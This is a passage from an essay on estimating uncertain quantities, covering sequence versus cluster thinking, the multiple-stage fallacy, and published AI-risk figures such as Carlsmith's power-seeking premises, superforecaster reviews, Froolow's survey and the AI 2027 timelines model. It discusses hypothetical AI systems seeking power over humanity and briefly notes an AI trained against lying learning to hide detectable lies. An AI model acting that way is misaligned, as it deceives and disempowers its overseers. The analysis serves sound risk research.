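| Speculative estimate | Its standard deviation | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.000001 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,001 |

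A huge claim loses weight only if its uncertainty grows with its size. Someone who underestimates that uncertainty will still get a huge number, as a sequence thinker would.

Karnofsky uses the method on Pascal's mugging. He would happily pay $1 for a reliable 10-in-N chance of saving N lives, however large N is, but he wouldn't pay a stranger who merely promises to save them. He can refuse without giving the promise a tiny probability, because his estimate of its value is spread over such an enormous range that he learns almost nothing from it. He relies instead on his usual view of giving money to strangers. He objects to a chain of reasoning in which someone doesn't feel confident enough to set the probability below one in a million, multiplies that by 10⁵⁰ lives, and concludes that a donation is worth 10⁴⁴ lives.

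Beckstead tested the formula with two confident models, one giving 1,000 with a standard deviation of 10 and the other giving 10,000 with a standard deviation of 100. The combined estimate is about 1,089. Beckstead thought this was wrong, since the second model makes a value near 1,000 almost impossible. Karnofsky defended the result because the first model is far more certain. Cotton-Barratt's diagnosis seems better. He argued that when two confident models are so far apart, one of them is badly wrong, and the modeler should find out which.

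Beckstead would instead have given each model a probability of being right and averaged their values. If you give the speculative calculation only a 1% chance of being right, an estimate of 1,000 units brings the average to about 11, and an estimate of a million brings it to about 10,000, so the large number dominates again. Karnofsky replied that his models are different ways of looking at one question, like several thermometers in a room, rather than rivals. That fits perspectives such as "experts like it" and "similar charities do well". It fits space colonisation less well, because the question there is partly whether a particular story about the future is true. If it is, the ordinary view of charities is wrong by a huge factor.

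Karnofsky warns that his model may be badly flawed, and Cotton-Barratt found that its worked example used medians while calling them expected values. Karnofsky added a disclaimer and published both. His most optimistic model had a median of 22,545 but a mean of about 156 billion, because it included a small chance of gigantic values. Combining it with two more cautious models gave a median of 961 and a mean of 5,289, so the method did limit the effect of those extreme values.

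Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) notes that Karnofsky seemed to favour Bayesian adjustments but saw serious difficulties in making them formally. The optimiser's curse is the tendency to overrate the option that looks best. If ten charities are all worth exactly 100 and your estimates are randomly off by about 20, the highest estimate will average about 131.

Adam Salisbury, a researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, responds to critics who want it to model uncertainty explicitly. He says that GiveWell already mostly deals with the curse by adjusting key inputs sceptically, though not always, and that it plans to check more routinely how sensitive its results are. The sequence thinker adjusted inputs in the same way with the 50% and 95% discounts. This is reasonable for vaccines, where a discount of 50% may be about the right size, but it can't correct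 a guess that might be wrong by a factor of a billion.

### The case for chains

Karnofsky thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, even more than it needs cluster thinking, partly because a chain shows its assumptions and other people can challenge them. He finds it hard to explain where his rough rules come from or how he weighs them. He says GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates have probably been more useful for provoking debate than for ranking charities.

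A chain can also lead to conclusions that people would have ruled out by convention. Karnofsky at first resisted the idea that aid does more good in poor countries than in rich ones, as well as effective altruists' views about global catastrophes. Both seemed to him to rest on naive chains of logic. He later found that people had researched the steps much more thoroughly than he'd realised. A chain also puts everything on one scale, which corrects mistakes like the one people made when they valued 2,000 birds and 200,000 birds about equally.

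He also thinks sequence thinkers end up understanding a subject more deeply. They ask naive questions at first but improve with study, while cluster thinkers tend to have sensible opinions from the start and improve much less.

Karnofsky's rule is to explore with sequence thinking and make the final choice with cluster thinking. GiveWell would estimate a charity's cost per life saved in detail, then give the figure limited weight in the recommendation. He makes an exception for promising new ideas. It can be worth acting on an idea that is probably flawed if doing so will expose it to criticism and improve it, and won't get in the way of a better bet. He puts GiveWell's founding in this category, since he expected many of its early beliefs to be wrong.

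### Weights that nobody can check

The main trouble with cluster thinking is that other people can't see the weights. Karnofsky has noticed that when intelligent cluster thinkers are asked for their reasons, they often give a single unconvincing one, and he suspects they're combining many. Helen Toner, who later sat on OpenAI's board, answered that this looks very much like rationalisation, in which someone who loses one argument produces another. Karnofsky agreed that the two are hard to tell apart and said he had made mistakes in both directions.

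Beckstead was at least as worried about fooling himself. If you have ten arguments and a critic refutes one, you can always say that you have nine left. He thought a good cluster thinker should re-examine the rest each time one fails. Sequence thinkers can also rationalise, by adjusting a guess until they like the answer, but the guess is written down where a critic can find it.

Perspectives can also overlap. In the charity example, experts may prefer vaccination because charities of that kind have a good record, and then the cluster thinker has counted one fact twice. Cotton-Barratt raised the same problem with the formula, since adding a slight variation of an existing model changes the answer even though you've learned almost nothing. Karnofsky agreed that you'd have to keep track of how the models are related. A reader named Colin Rust showed how to do this with a table of the correlations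 between models, but someone would have to guess those correlations.

Caps can also lead to strange choices. Wiblin imagined a cluster thinker who believes that the solar system is all there is, gives the space charity five out of five for potential impact, and still prefers another charity. If astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger, the preference stays the same, because the space charity already has the maximum score. Karnofsky didn't think this was necessarily irrational, and his formula could give the same result if the discovery made the estimate much more uncertain. But it's hard to see why the discovery would do that, since knowing how many stars exist makes one part of the calculation more reliable.

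Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, thought that the enormous gaps in estimated value between causes often come from comparing them unfairly. People may count the effects on all future generations for space research but only the lives saved this decade for vaccination. If you make the most ambitious case for each, he said, they won't differ by a factor of ten billion. Karnofsky agreed that this narrows the gap, but thought that guesses about such distant effects would still outweigh the other considerations. Shulman's suggestion is a good check before applying any cap, because it may remove the problem without hiding anything.

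### The Rootclaim debate

A public debate about the origin of Covid, covered by Astral Codex Ten, is an example of arguing from a long chain of guesses when both sides want to win. One side was the entrepreneur Saar Wilf, who has been developing Rootclaim since 2016, a method that uses Bayes' rule and is meant to weigh evidence without the usual human biases. With $100,000 at stake, Wilf argued that the virus came from a laboratory, and Peter Miller argued that it passed naturally from animals to people. Both judges sided with Miller.

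This kind of analysis starts with the odds of one origin against the other and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if one explanation is true than if the other is. A positive mammogram has a ratio of about eight for breast cancer, which researchers got by testing thousands of women. There are no similar sets of laboratory and natural pandemics to compare, so the ratios for Covid are mostly guesses.

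Small disagreements about ratios can compound quickly. Suppose two people assess ten pieces of evidence, and their ratios always differ by a factor of three. If each gives the higher ratio about half the time, at random, their final odds will typically differ by a factor of about 30. If the same person gives the higher ratio every time, the factor will be about 59,000. Debaters are likely to be closer to the second case, because each is arguing for one side.

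Each ratio also has to take into account the evidence already counted. Many of the first known cases had links to a market in Wuhan that sold live animals. Someone might judge this 50 times likelier if the virus came from an animal, then multiply by another 20 because investigators found traces of the virus in the market (both figures are invented). But once infected people were in the market, investigators would probably have found traces wherever the virus came from, so the second ratio should be near 1.

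Miller gave some odds so extreme that Alexander made fun of them and described them as partly a joke. Miller later convinced him that they were entirely a joke, and Alexander blamed himself because many readers had held the poor calculations against Miller. The mistake is easy to make because someone who sees only the final odds can't tell a parody from a careful analysis.

A cap on the final odds would have helped here. If you think there is a 1% chance that your whole analysis is worthless, it shouldn't shift your odds by more than a factor of about a hundred, as Alexander had said of the arguments about the collider. But a cap doesn't show which side the evidence favours, and the debate didn't settle that for everyone. Wilf wrote a long response to the arguments for a natural origin.

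### An argument among AI policy workers

In 2025, people working on AI policy argued about which style suits their work. One had come back from an effective altruist conference where others kept saying that a particular policy victory wouldn't matter without a further, harder one. This person thought the first victory was still worth having because it could matter even if the harder one never came. Someone who had moved from sequence thinking to cluster thinking agreed and quoted Karnofsky.

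A third participant was confused by this, because anyone who can describe how the first victory helps on its own can put that in their model, and a sequence thinker can do so as easily as anyone else. The reply was that sequence thinkers tend to draw simple diagrams with too few arrows and then mistake one route to success for the only one. The third participant thought that the meaning of the terms was changing, and that the claim about sequence thinkers' tendencies was probably based on a vague impression.

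The third participant was right about the terms. Suppose a policy campaign raises the chance of the first victory from 10% to 20%, and the harder victory has a 5% chance. If success requires both, the campaign adds half a percentage point to the chance of success. If the first victory alone also has a 10% chance of being enough, the campaign adds about 1.5 points. Both calculations are sequence thinking, and the second includes another route to success. But the cluster thinkers may be right about the habit of considering only one route, since Hanson's ten conditions for cryonics also covered only one.

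*Bridge thinking and wall thinking*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, describes a similar disagreement without using Karnofsky's terms. Every brick makes a wall a little better, but half a bridge is useless. The post's example of wall thinking is work on safety standards for testing AI models, which seems helpful even if nobody can say exactly how it would prevent a disaster. Its example of bridge thinking is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-founded by Yudkowsky, which asks for an international treaty because it believes anything less would be insufficient.

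One kind of work can also follow the other. One commenter imagined that today's tools for seeing inside AI models are too weak for small improvements to matter, but that once they are good enough, every further improvement will help. Another compared AI safety to climate policy, where the Paris Agreement depended on thousands of people in small jobs, such as designing instruments to measure gas in ice cores. Losing any one of those people would hardly have mattered, but losing most of them might have prevented the treaty.

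## AI risk figures built from guessed parts

Most people who state a p(doom) give a single number. A few have instead listed the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, guessed the probability of each and multiplied the guesses, as Hanson did for cryonics. Karnofsky's warning that one wrong step can ruin a chain of reasoning applies to these estimates too, but listing the steps lets other people examine them.

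The main example is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith worries about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they would gain from power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Power helps with almost any goal, so he expects such a system to seek it if its designers get its goals wrong.

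His argument has six premises, and each probability assumes that the premises above it are true:

| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
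| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces how good the future could be | 95% | 5.1% |

He gives reasons for each figure. For example, he gives premise 2 a 20% chance of being false because collections of specialised systems might do the same work without anyone needing an APS system. He thinks tests would probably reveal many problems before release, which lowers his figure for premise 3. He has doubts about premise 5 because a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the loss of all human power.

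Carlsmith asks readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. His central estimate ranged from about 1% to 10% depending on his mood, and when he tried low and high guesses for the premises, the product ran from about 1% to 40%. Modest changes also move the product a lot. Lowering the probability of every premise by ten percentage points reduces it to 1.6%, while raising each by ten, and capping the last at 100%, increases it to 12.7%. He also thought the premises left out some routes to disaster, and would have added a percentage point or two for those.

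He had two other doubts that don't appear in the table. Detailed visions of the future tend to be wrong, and most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who had chosen to work on it because it worried them. He says he tried "hazily" to allow for both in his probabilities. Readers can't tell how much he adjusted them, so part of the estimate is as hidden as it would be if he had given only the 5% figure.

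In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he didn't give new figures for the premises. Raising premise 5 from 40% to 80% would have doubled the product to about 10%, but so would smaller increases in several premises, which would call for different counterarguments. Readers therefore can't dispute the revised figure step by step, as they could the original 5%.

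### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks that people who estimate a probability by multiplying the probabilities of a list of steps usually get an answer that is too low. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%.

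By late March 2016 Trump had got through four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of getting through the remaining two, although those figures were supposed to assume that he had already got through the first four.

The multiplication is sound. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

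The later terms are hard to judge. Suppose a candidate has a 30% chance of being strong and a 70% chance of being weak, and must pass six stages. A strong candidate has a 95% chance of passing each stage, and a weak one has a 30% chance (these figures are invented). Before the race starts, his chance of passing any particular stage is just under 50%, and multiplying six of those gives 1.5%. His real chance of passing all six is 22%, because a strong candidate usually passes them all. Each stage he passes is evidence that he is strong, so the correct probabilities to multiply are 50%, 67%, 83%, 91%, 94% and 95%.

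Yudkowsky thinks people who imagine early stages succeeding change their minds much less than they would if they saw it happen. He says they are also reluctant to write down figures like 95% and overlook other routes to the same outcome. He argues that splitting an outcome into enough stages can make anything look unlikely, and he advises against using the method at all.

His other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works. Kaufman (2016) objected in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that each of his probabilities assumed everything earlier in the list had gone right. For instance, he had given a low probability to a simulation of his brain being too expensive to run, because a society that had got that far would have cheap computers. He also hadn't been looking for a low answer, and would have signed up for cryonics if the result had passed a threshold he chose in advance.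 He admitted that an early version left a 75% chance of failure for "other reasons", which he had later fixed.

Kaufman also pointed out that businesses routinely use the method to predict how many visitors to a website will buy something. They estimate the share who get through each step, which he says works much better than guessing the overall rate. That's a good defence of multiplying, but a business can count its visitors at each step, and nobody can count how often a trillion-dollar AI disaster leads to the end of human power. Kaufman was right, though, that we can't learn how often the method fails from two bad examples.

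### Soares against Carlsmith

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares says that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with an overall probability near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspects that the multi-step format produced it.

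Carlsmith anticipated the problem and included a version with only three premises. He gave 65% to APS systems being possible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to unsafe ones causing a catastrophe, which makes 4.6%. If the number of steps had determined his answer, this version should have given a higher figure than the six-premise one. It should have been at least as high in any case, because any future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies these three. The shortfall is small enough to be noise, as he says of such differences. But this is a weak test, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep the two versions consistent.

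Soares tried the same thing on himself. He got 77% with three steps (85%, 95% and 95%) and about 69% with six. He took the drop as a sign that he hadn't fully avoided the fallacy either.

Soares also complained that Carlsmith had treated catastrophe as the outcome that requires several conditions to hold. You could as easily list conditions for survival, such as at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and competent researchers who take the problem seriously. Someone who gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at 22.5%. Soares used these numbers, which he didn't endorse, to show that the same modest uncertainty can make either outcome look unlikely.

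Carlsmith replied in Soares's review that this depends on whether survival needs all three. If humanity still had a 20% chance when one of them was missing, its overall chance would be 38%. He thinks some claims do require many separate things to happen, such as lightning striking you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, and that a good argument should have as many steps as there are separate things that have to happen. He thinks three is close to the minimum for AI catastrophe, since AI has to arrive, making it safe has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it.

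I think Carlsmith is right about this, but that doesn't settle whether his conditional probabilities were high enough. He agreed that something could connect his premises, such as very fast progress in AI or a generally incompetent response from the world, and he wanted to try versions of the argument that made these factors explicit. If the world did respond incompetently, several of his premises would become more likely together, just as a strong candidate is more likely to pass each stage.

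A survey in Froolow's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022) gives some idea of how large the effect is. It asked 42 people interested in AI risk for probabilities on a modified list of Carlsmith's steps, and for a direct estimate of the chance that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe once somebody has invented human-level AI. Multiplying the average answers for the steps gave 18.7%, while the average direct estimate was 23.2%. For the 14 who considered themselves at least marginal experts, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. Estimating by steps therefore lowered the answer by about a fifth or a quarter. People who answer both questions in one sitting may try to make their answers agree, so the real effect could be larger, but it would have to be far larger to explain the difference between 5% and 77%.

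### What the reviewers disagreed about

In 2023 Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report and give their own figures for the six premises. Open Philanthropy paid for the work. The table compares their combined figures with the other two sets:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 90% |
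| 3. Safe ones are much harder | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 69% | 0.2% |
| Own overall estimate | 5% | 77% or more | 1% |

The superforecasters thought it about twice as likely as Carlsmith did that people would build APS systems that are hard to make safe (42% against 21%). Their overall estimate, in the bottom row, is lower because they thought such systems, once built, were much less likely to do a trillion dollars of damage and go on to take power from humanity. Carlsmith put that chance at 26%, and the superforecasters' figures imply about 1%.

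Soares disagreed with Carlsmith on the same point, but in the opposite direction. Carlsmith expected warning shots, incidents in which weaker AI systems misbehave badly enough to frighten people but fail to take over. Soares thinks that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage will very probably be able to kill everyone, so there will be few warning shots. He also expects the world to ignore any it gets. He says the coronavirus pandemic was a ten-trillion-dollar warning, and governments still hadn't banned risky experiments on viruses.

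Carlsmith had doubts about warning shots, since a company that penalises an AI for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that people can detect. But he could easily imagine a failed AI takeover that killed 50 million people leading to research bans and international agreements, and he pointed to how strongly countries reacted to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Soares agreed about such an extreme case but thought an AI was unlikely to kill that many people and still fail to take over.

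Breaking the risk figure into parts let the two sides find this argument, which is much better than one between "5%" and "77%" because both can bring evidence about nuclear accidents, pandemics and how AI companies respond to their own failures.

The superforecasters' numbers are also less rigorous than they look. Multiplying their median answers to each question gives 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave when they estimated the whole chain directly. The multiple-stage fallacy may explain some of the gap, but the product of the medians need not equal the median of the forecasters' individual products. The same group also gave an 80% chance to APS systems by 2070 but only a 40% chance to artificial general intelligence by then. Both figures can be right because the definitions differ, but a reader who doesn't notice this will misread any chain that starts with one of them.

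Carlsmith moved only a little towards their figures. He wasn't persuaded by their written reasons, and he wasn't sure how much their record on shorter-term questions should count here. He also saw no reason to defer on premise 6, because whether losing power would ruin humanity's future is largely an ethical question.

### How "Dissolving AI Risk" reached 1.6%

Froolow, whose background is in health economics, wrote for a competition run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker offering prizes for arguments that would change its estimates. The fund put the chance of catastrophe from human-level AI at about 15% and gave 3% as an example of a figure that would make it change direction. Froolow's headline figure was 1.6%, drawn from a survey whose average answers give 18.7% when multiplied together.

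The method comes from a 2018 paper in which Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord tackled the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that plausible guesses suggest a universe full of civilisations although we can't see any. Froolow explains their answer with an example from Alexander. If God tossed a coin and made ten billion alien civilisations for heads and none for tails, the average would be five billion, but it wouldn't be strange to see none. So the whole range of possibilities matters, not only the average.

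Froolow picked one person's answer to each of the six questions about AI at random, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or more. Many were low because a single low answer makes the product low, and the other answers can't raise it since none can exceed 100%. For example, if four answers are 60% and the fifth is 10%, their product is about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves it unchanged.

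That is a useful fact about the answers, but it doesn't make the average risk low. Suppose a chain has two steps, and at each step half of the people asked say 10% and half say 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Most are low, but their ordinary average is 25%, the same as multiplying the average answers, 50% and 50%. The two figures always match if you draw the answers independently, so an ordinary average of Froolow's products should be about 18.7%. Froolow says a simple average gives "perhaps around 15%".

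The 1.6% is a different kind of average, the geometric mean of the odds. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. In the two-step example, the geometric mean of the four products is 9%.

### Which mean a decision needs

Suppose two equally credible models of a disaster give it probabilities of 0.1% and 20%. The arithmetic mean is (0.1% + 20%) / 2, or about 10%. The geometric mean is √(0.001 × 0.2), or about 1.4%. Froolow instead took the geometric mean of the odds and converted it back to a probability, which gives about 1.6% here.

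The arithmetic mean is the right average for someone who has to act. If each model is right in 1,000 of 2,000 situations like this, the expected number of disasters is 200 where the pessimistic model is right and one where the optimistic model is right. That is 201 in 2,000, or about 10%. An insurer who charged £1.40 for a policy that paid £100 after a disaster would lose more than £8 per policy on average.

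The geometric mean also depends heavily on exactly how small the smaller guess is:

| Optimistic model | Pessimistic model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 0.01% | 20% | 10% | 0.45% |
| 0.001% | 20% | 10% | 0.14% |

The three rows are nearly the same for making a decision, because each gives an even chance that you face a 20% risk. But the geometric mean falls tenfold when the optimist's estimate becomes 100 times smaller. If the optimist said 0%, the geometric mean would be zero however high the other model's estimate was. Froolow had to change every 0% in the survey to 1%, and every 100% to 99%, before converting the answers to odds.

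Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum used a coin example to argue that taking the geometric mean of probabilities can give the wrong answer. You toss a fair coin, then a second coin that lands heads 99% of the time if the first landed heads, and 1% of the time if it didn't. The chance that the second coin lands heads is 50%. The geometric mean of 99% and 1% is 9.9%, and the same calculation gives 9.9% for tails, so the two don't add up to 100%. The geometric mean of the odds does give 50% here, because 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 cancel out.

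But this works only when the two possibilities mirror each other. Another example was a button that wins you $80 or loses you $20, when your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean is 25%, so pressing the button gains you $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, and at that chance you would lose $11 on average, so you wouldn't press it.

The geometric mean of odds can be a reasonable way to combine several people's forecasts of the same event. Suppose three forecasters say 10%, 1% and 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 3.7%, and nearly all of it comes from one person, who may be a poor forecaster. The geometric mean of the odds is about 1%. A forum reader argued that Froolow's survey was closer to this situation than to the coins. One of the critics agreed and proposed combining people's answers to each question geometrically, simulating the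 whole chain, and then taking the arithmetic mean of the results. That seems sensible, because it handles disagreement between people separately from the uncertainty that remains after their answers are combined.

Froolow accepts that 1.6% is debatable as the fair betting price, but says that the spread matters more than any average. If half of the possible worlds are nearly safe and a few are very dangerous, it would be valuable to find out which kind we live in before spending a fortune on protection. But the spread of the survey answers is a spread of opinions, and it doesn't show that there are safe and dangerous worlds that research could tell apart. You could describe a 10% risk as an even chance of 1% or 19%, or of 9.9% or 10.1%. Only the first description makes research look worthwhile, and you need a reason for choosing it.

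The random mixing also discards the connections between each person's answers. The simulation can combine a pessimist's answer about making AI safe with an optimist's answer about containing it, although a person who is gloomy about one is probably gloomy about the other. Suppose one person says 90% to all six questions and another says 10% to all six. If you multiply each person's answers separately, you get 53% and almost zero, which average 27%. If you mix their answers at random, the average is 1.6%. Froolow says the method is "incredibly brittle" when the inputs are related like this. This is the multiple-stage fallacy again, and running 5,000 simulations doesn't help because they all leave out the same connection.

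The survey's separate questions showed a disagreement that the 18.7% total alone would have hidden. The self-described experts gave a 76% chance that a misbehaving AI would go on to take power from humanity, while respondents as a whole gave 57%. This was the largest single disagreement between the two groups, and Carlsmith, Soares and the superforecasters were divided over the same premise. Putting the experts' 76% into the overall chain raises its total from 18.7% to about 25%, a little over half of the way to the experts' 29.6%, so Froolow exaggerates in saying that this one question explains almost all of the difference between the groups' totals.

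### The AI 2027 timelines model

Guessed inputs can produce a date as well as a probability. In April 2025 a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Scott Alexander was one of the writers. The group also published a timelines model with it, which estimated when an AI would be able to do the work of the best programmers faster and more cheaply than they can.

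Part of the model extends a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then works out the longest task an AI can complete at a given success rate. This is the AI's time horizon, and it had been doubling every few months. To turn the trend into a date, you need the present horizon, the time each doubling takes, the horizon a superhuman programmer would need, and the shape of the curve. METR's data provide a lot of evidence on the present horizon and the recent doubling time. The modellers had to guess the other two, and ran many simulations with inputs drawn from ranges.

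The shape of the curve turned out to matter most. On a steady curve, every doubling takes the same time. The modellers also gave substantial weight to an accelerating curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

However large n gets, the first n doublings take no more than 10T in total, where T is the length of the first. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length.

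The table shows what this does, using a first doubling of four and a half months and a working year of 2,000 hours:

| Horizon today | Horizon needed | Steady curve | Accelerating curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1 working month | 42 months | 28 months |
| 15 minutes | 1 working year | 58 months | 34 months |
| 15 minutes | 3 working years | 65 months | 35 months |
| 1 second | 1 working year | 102 months | 41 months |

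In the last row, an AI that can only do one-second tasks today reaches year-long tasks about seven months after one that can already do 15-minute tasks. On the steady curve, it would be nearly four years behind.

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model. A central complaint was that choosing the accelerating curve largely determines the predicted date, so measurements of present-day AI hardly affect it. Titotal, who thought the modellers had little evidence for the curve, considered rough models a useful exercise but objected to people treating this one as rigorous research.

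Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, accepted some of the criticisms, including that the model mishandled AI speeding up its own development. He and his colleagues made corrections, but they still thought acceleration was plausible, because an AI that can do anything a person can do, however long it takes, has in effect an infinite horizon. A steady curve never reaches infinity, so it has to bend upwards at some point for AI to match people at everything.

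That is a good reason to expect some acceleration eventually, but it doesn't show whether the bend has started, or why each doubling should be 10% shorter instead of 2%. At 2%, the horizon would take almost 19 years to become infinite, which is 50 times the length of the first doubling instead of ten times. Drawing the other inputs from ranges can't make up for this, because the spread of dates then mostly reflects uncertainty within curves that the modellers chose by judgement. Titotal could find the accelerating curve and object to it only because the group had published its equations and code, and not just a forecast of "probably 2027".

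The group later replaced the model. In its update for the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder, an AI that can take over the programming at an AI company, from late 2029 to mid-2028. He did so partly because he had cut one of his guessed requirements, the length of task such an AI must be able to handle, from three years to one year.

Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so on a steady curve with a doubling every four months, the lower requirement brings the date forward by about six months, a third of the total move. On the accelerating curve in the table, it brings the date forward by less than two months. Because the group published its inputs, readers can see that the forecast moved partly because Kokotajlo changed his mind about what the job requires. If they saw only the two medians, they might think that AI had progressed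 much faster than he expected. Readers who still think the job requires three years can add the months back to the forecast.

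## Disagreement over AI risk figures and their use in policy

Few people who put a figure on AI risk publish inputs that readers can change. More often, researchers ask a group for a percentage and report the median, which journalists and politicians then quote. These medians differ widely between groups, and the same group can give a very different answer if asked in a different way.

### Experts and superforecasters

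Narayanan and Kapoor considered the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the best exercise of its kind so far. Over four months, 169 experts and superforecasters discussed questions about nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and the organisers paid for arguments that persuaded others. "Extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and "catastrophe" meant more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. Alexander notes in *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten) that even the Black Death, which killed about a fifth of the world's people, might not qualify as a catastrophe because it took decades.

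The table combines the medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* with the AI figures in *AI as Normal Technology*. The experts in the AI rows are AI specialists.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause, median | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause, median | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI, median | 3% | 0.38% |
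| Extinction from AI, middle half of answers | 0.25% to 12% | about 0% to 1% |

The experts' median estimate of AI risk is about eight times the superforecasters'. The experts disagree even more among themselves: the top of the middle half of their estimates is 48 times the bottom. A politician who consults two AI experts may therefore hear estimates further apart than the two groups' medians. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal cites a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

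Some tournament participants, mostly superforecasters, put the risk at exactly zero, according to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*. They probably meant that it was astronomically low, since nobody can be completely certain that humanity will survive.

Few people changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence confirming what they already believe when the results are unlikely to embarrass them. Karger and colleagues point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

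Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried than most, blamed the format, saying the organisers spread the discussion over 59 questions. He also said he noticed nobody with much expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

A later project partly tested McCluskey's complaint, because it dealt only with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the project brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The gap is larger than in the tournament partly because the organisers picked people who disagreed. But the result makes it harder to believe that the experts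 and superforecasters in the tournament would have agreed if they had had fewer questions to discuss.

Most participants in the tournament expected human-level AI by 2100, so they mainly disagreed about what would happen afterwards. When the organisers asked superforecasters to suppose such AI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the probability of extinction rose only from 0.38% to 1%. Carlsmith's reviewers had likewise split over whether dangerous systems would go on to take power from humanity.

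Each group's credentials have a weakness, which makes it hard to choose between the groups on that basis. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the expert sample leaned towards people who already worried about extinction. Half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions that closed within about two years. Participants who were good at predicting others' answers gave lower risks, but a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that Samotsvety and Metaculus, which have done very well in Alexander's contests, give higher figures for AI than the average superforecaster.

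Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, far above both groups. He couldn't find a good reason to dismiss the tournament, since the participants were skilled, had sensible incentives and did well on questions with plenty of past data. He also wishes people who doubt vaccines would defer to experts, so refusing to do so himself seemed hypocritical. He moved to 20–25%, about a third of the way to the AI experts' median, which he said was as low as his intuition would go. He took some comfort that the experts and superforecasters had refused to defer to each other too.

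### Percentages and odds

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI. In a follow-up, the organisers gave the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI, making the AI figure 600,000 times lower than before.

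titotal attributes this to anchoring and thinks that it may work in both directions. Odds of "1 in X" make people think of lotteries and lightning. Percentages in everyday life are almost always between 1 and 100, so someone who thinks an event is very unlikely may say 1% because it's the smallest number that feels natural. At least one of the two medians has to be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

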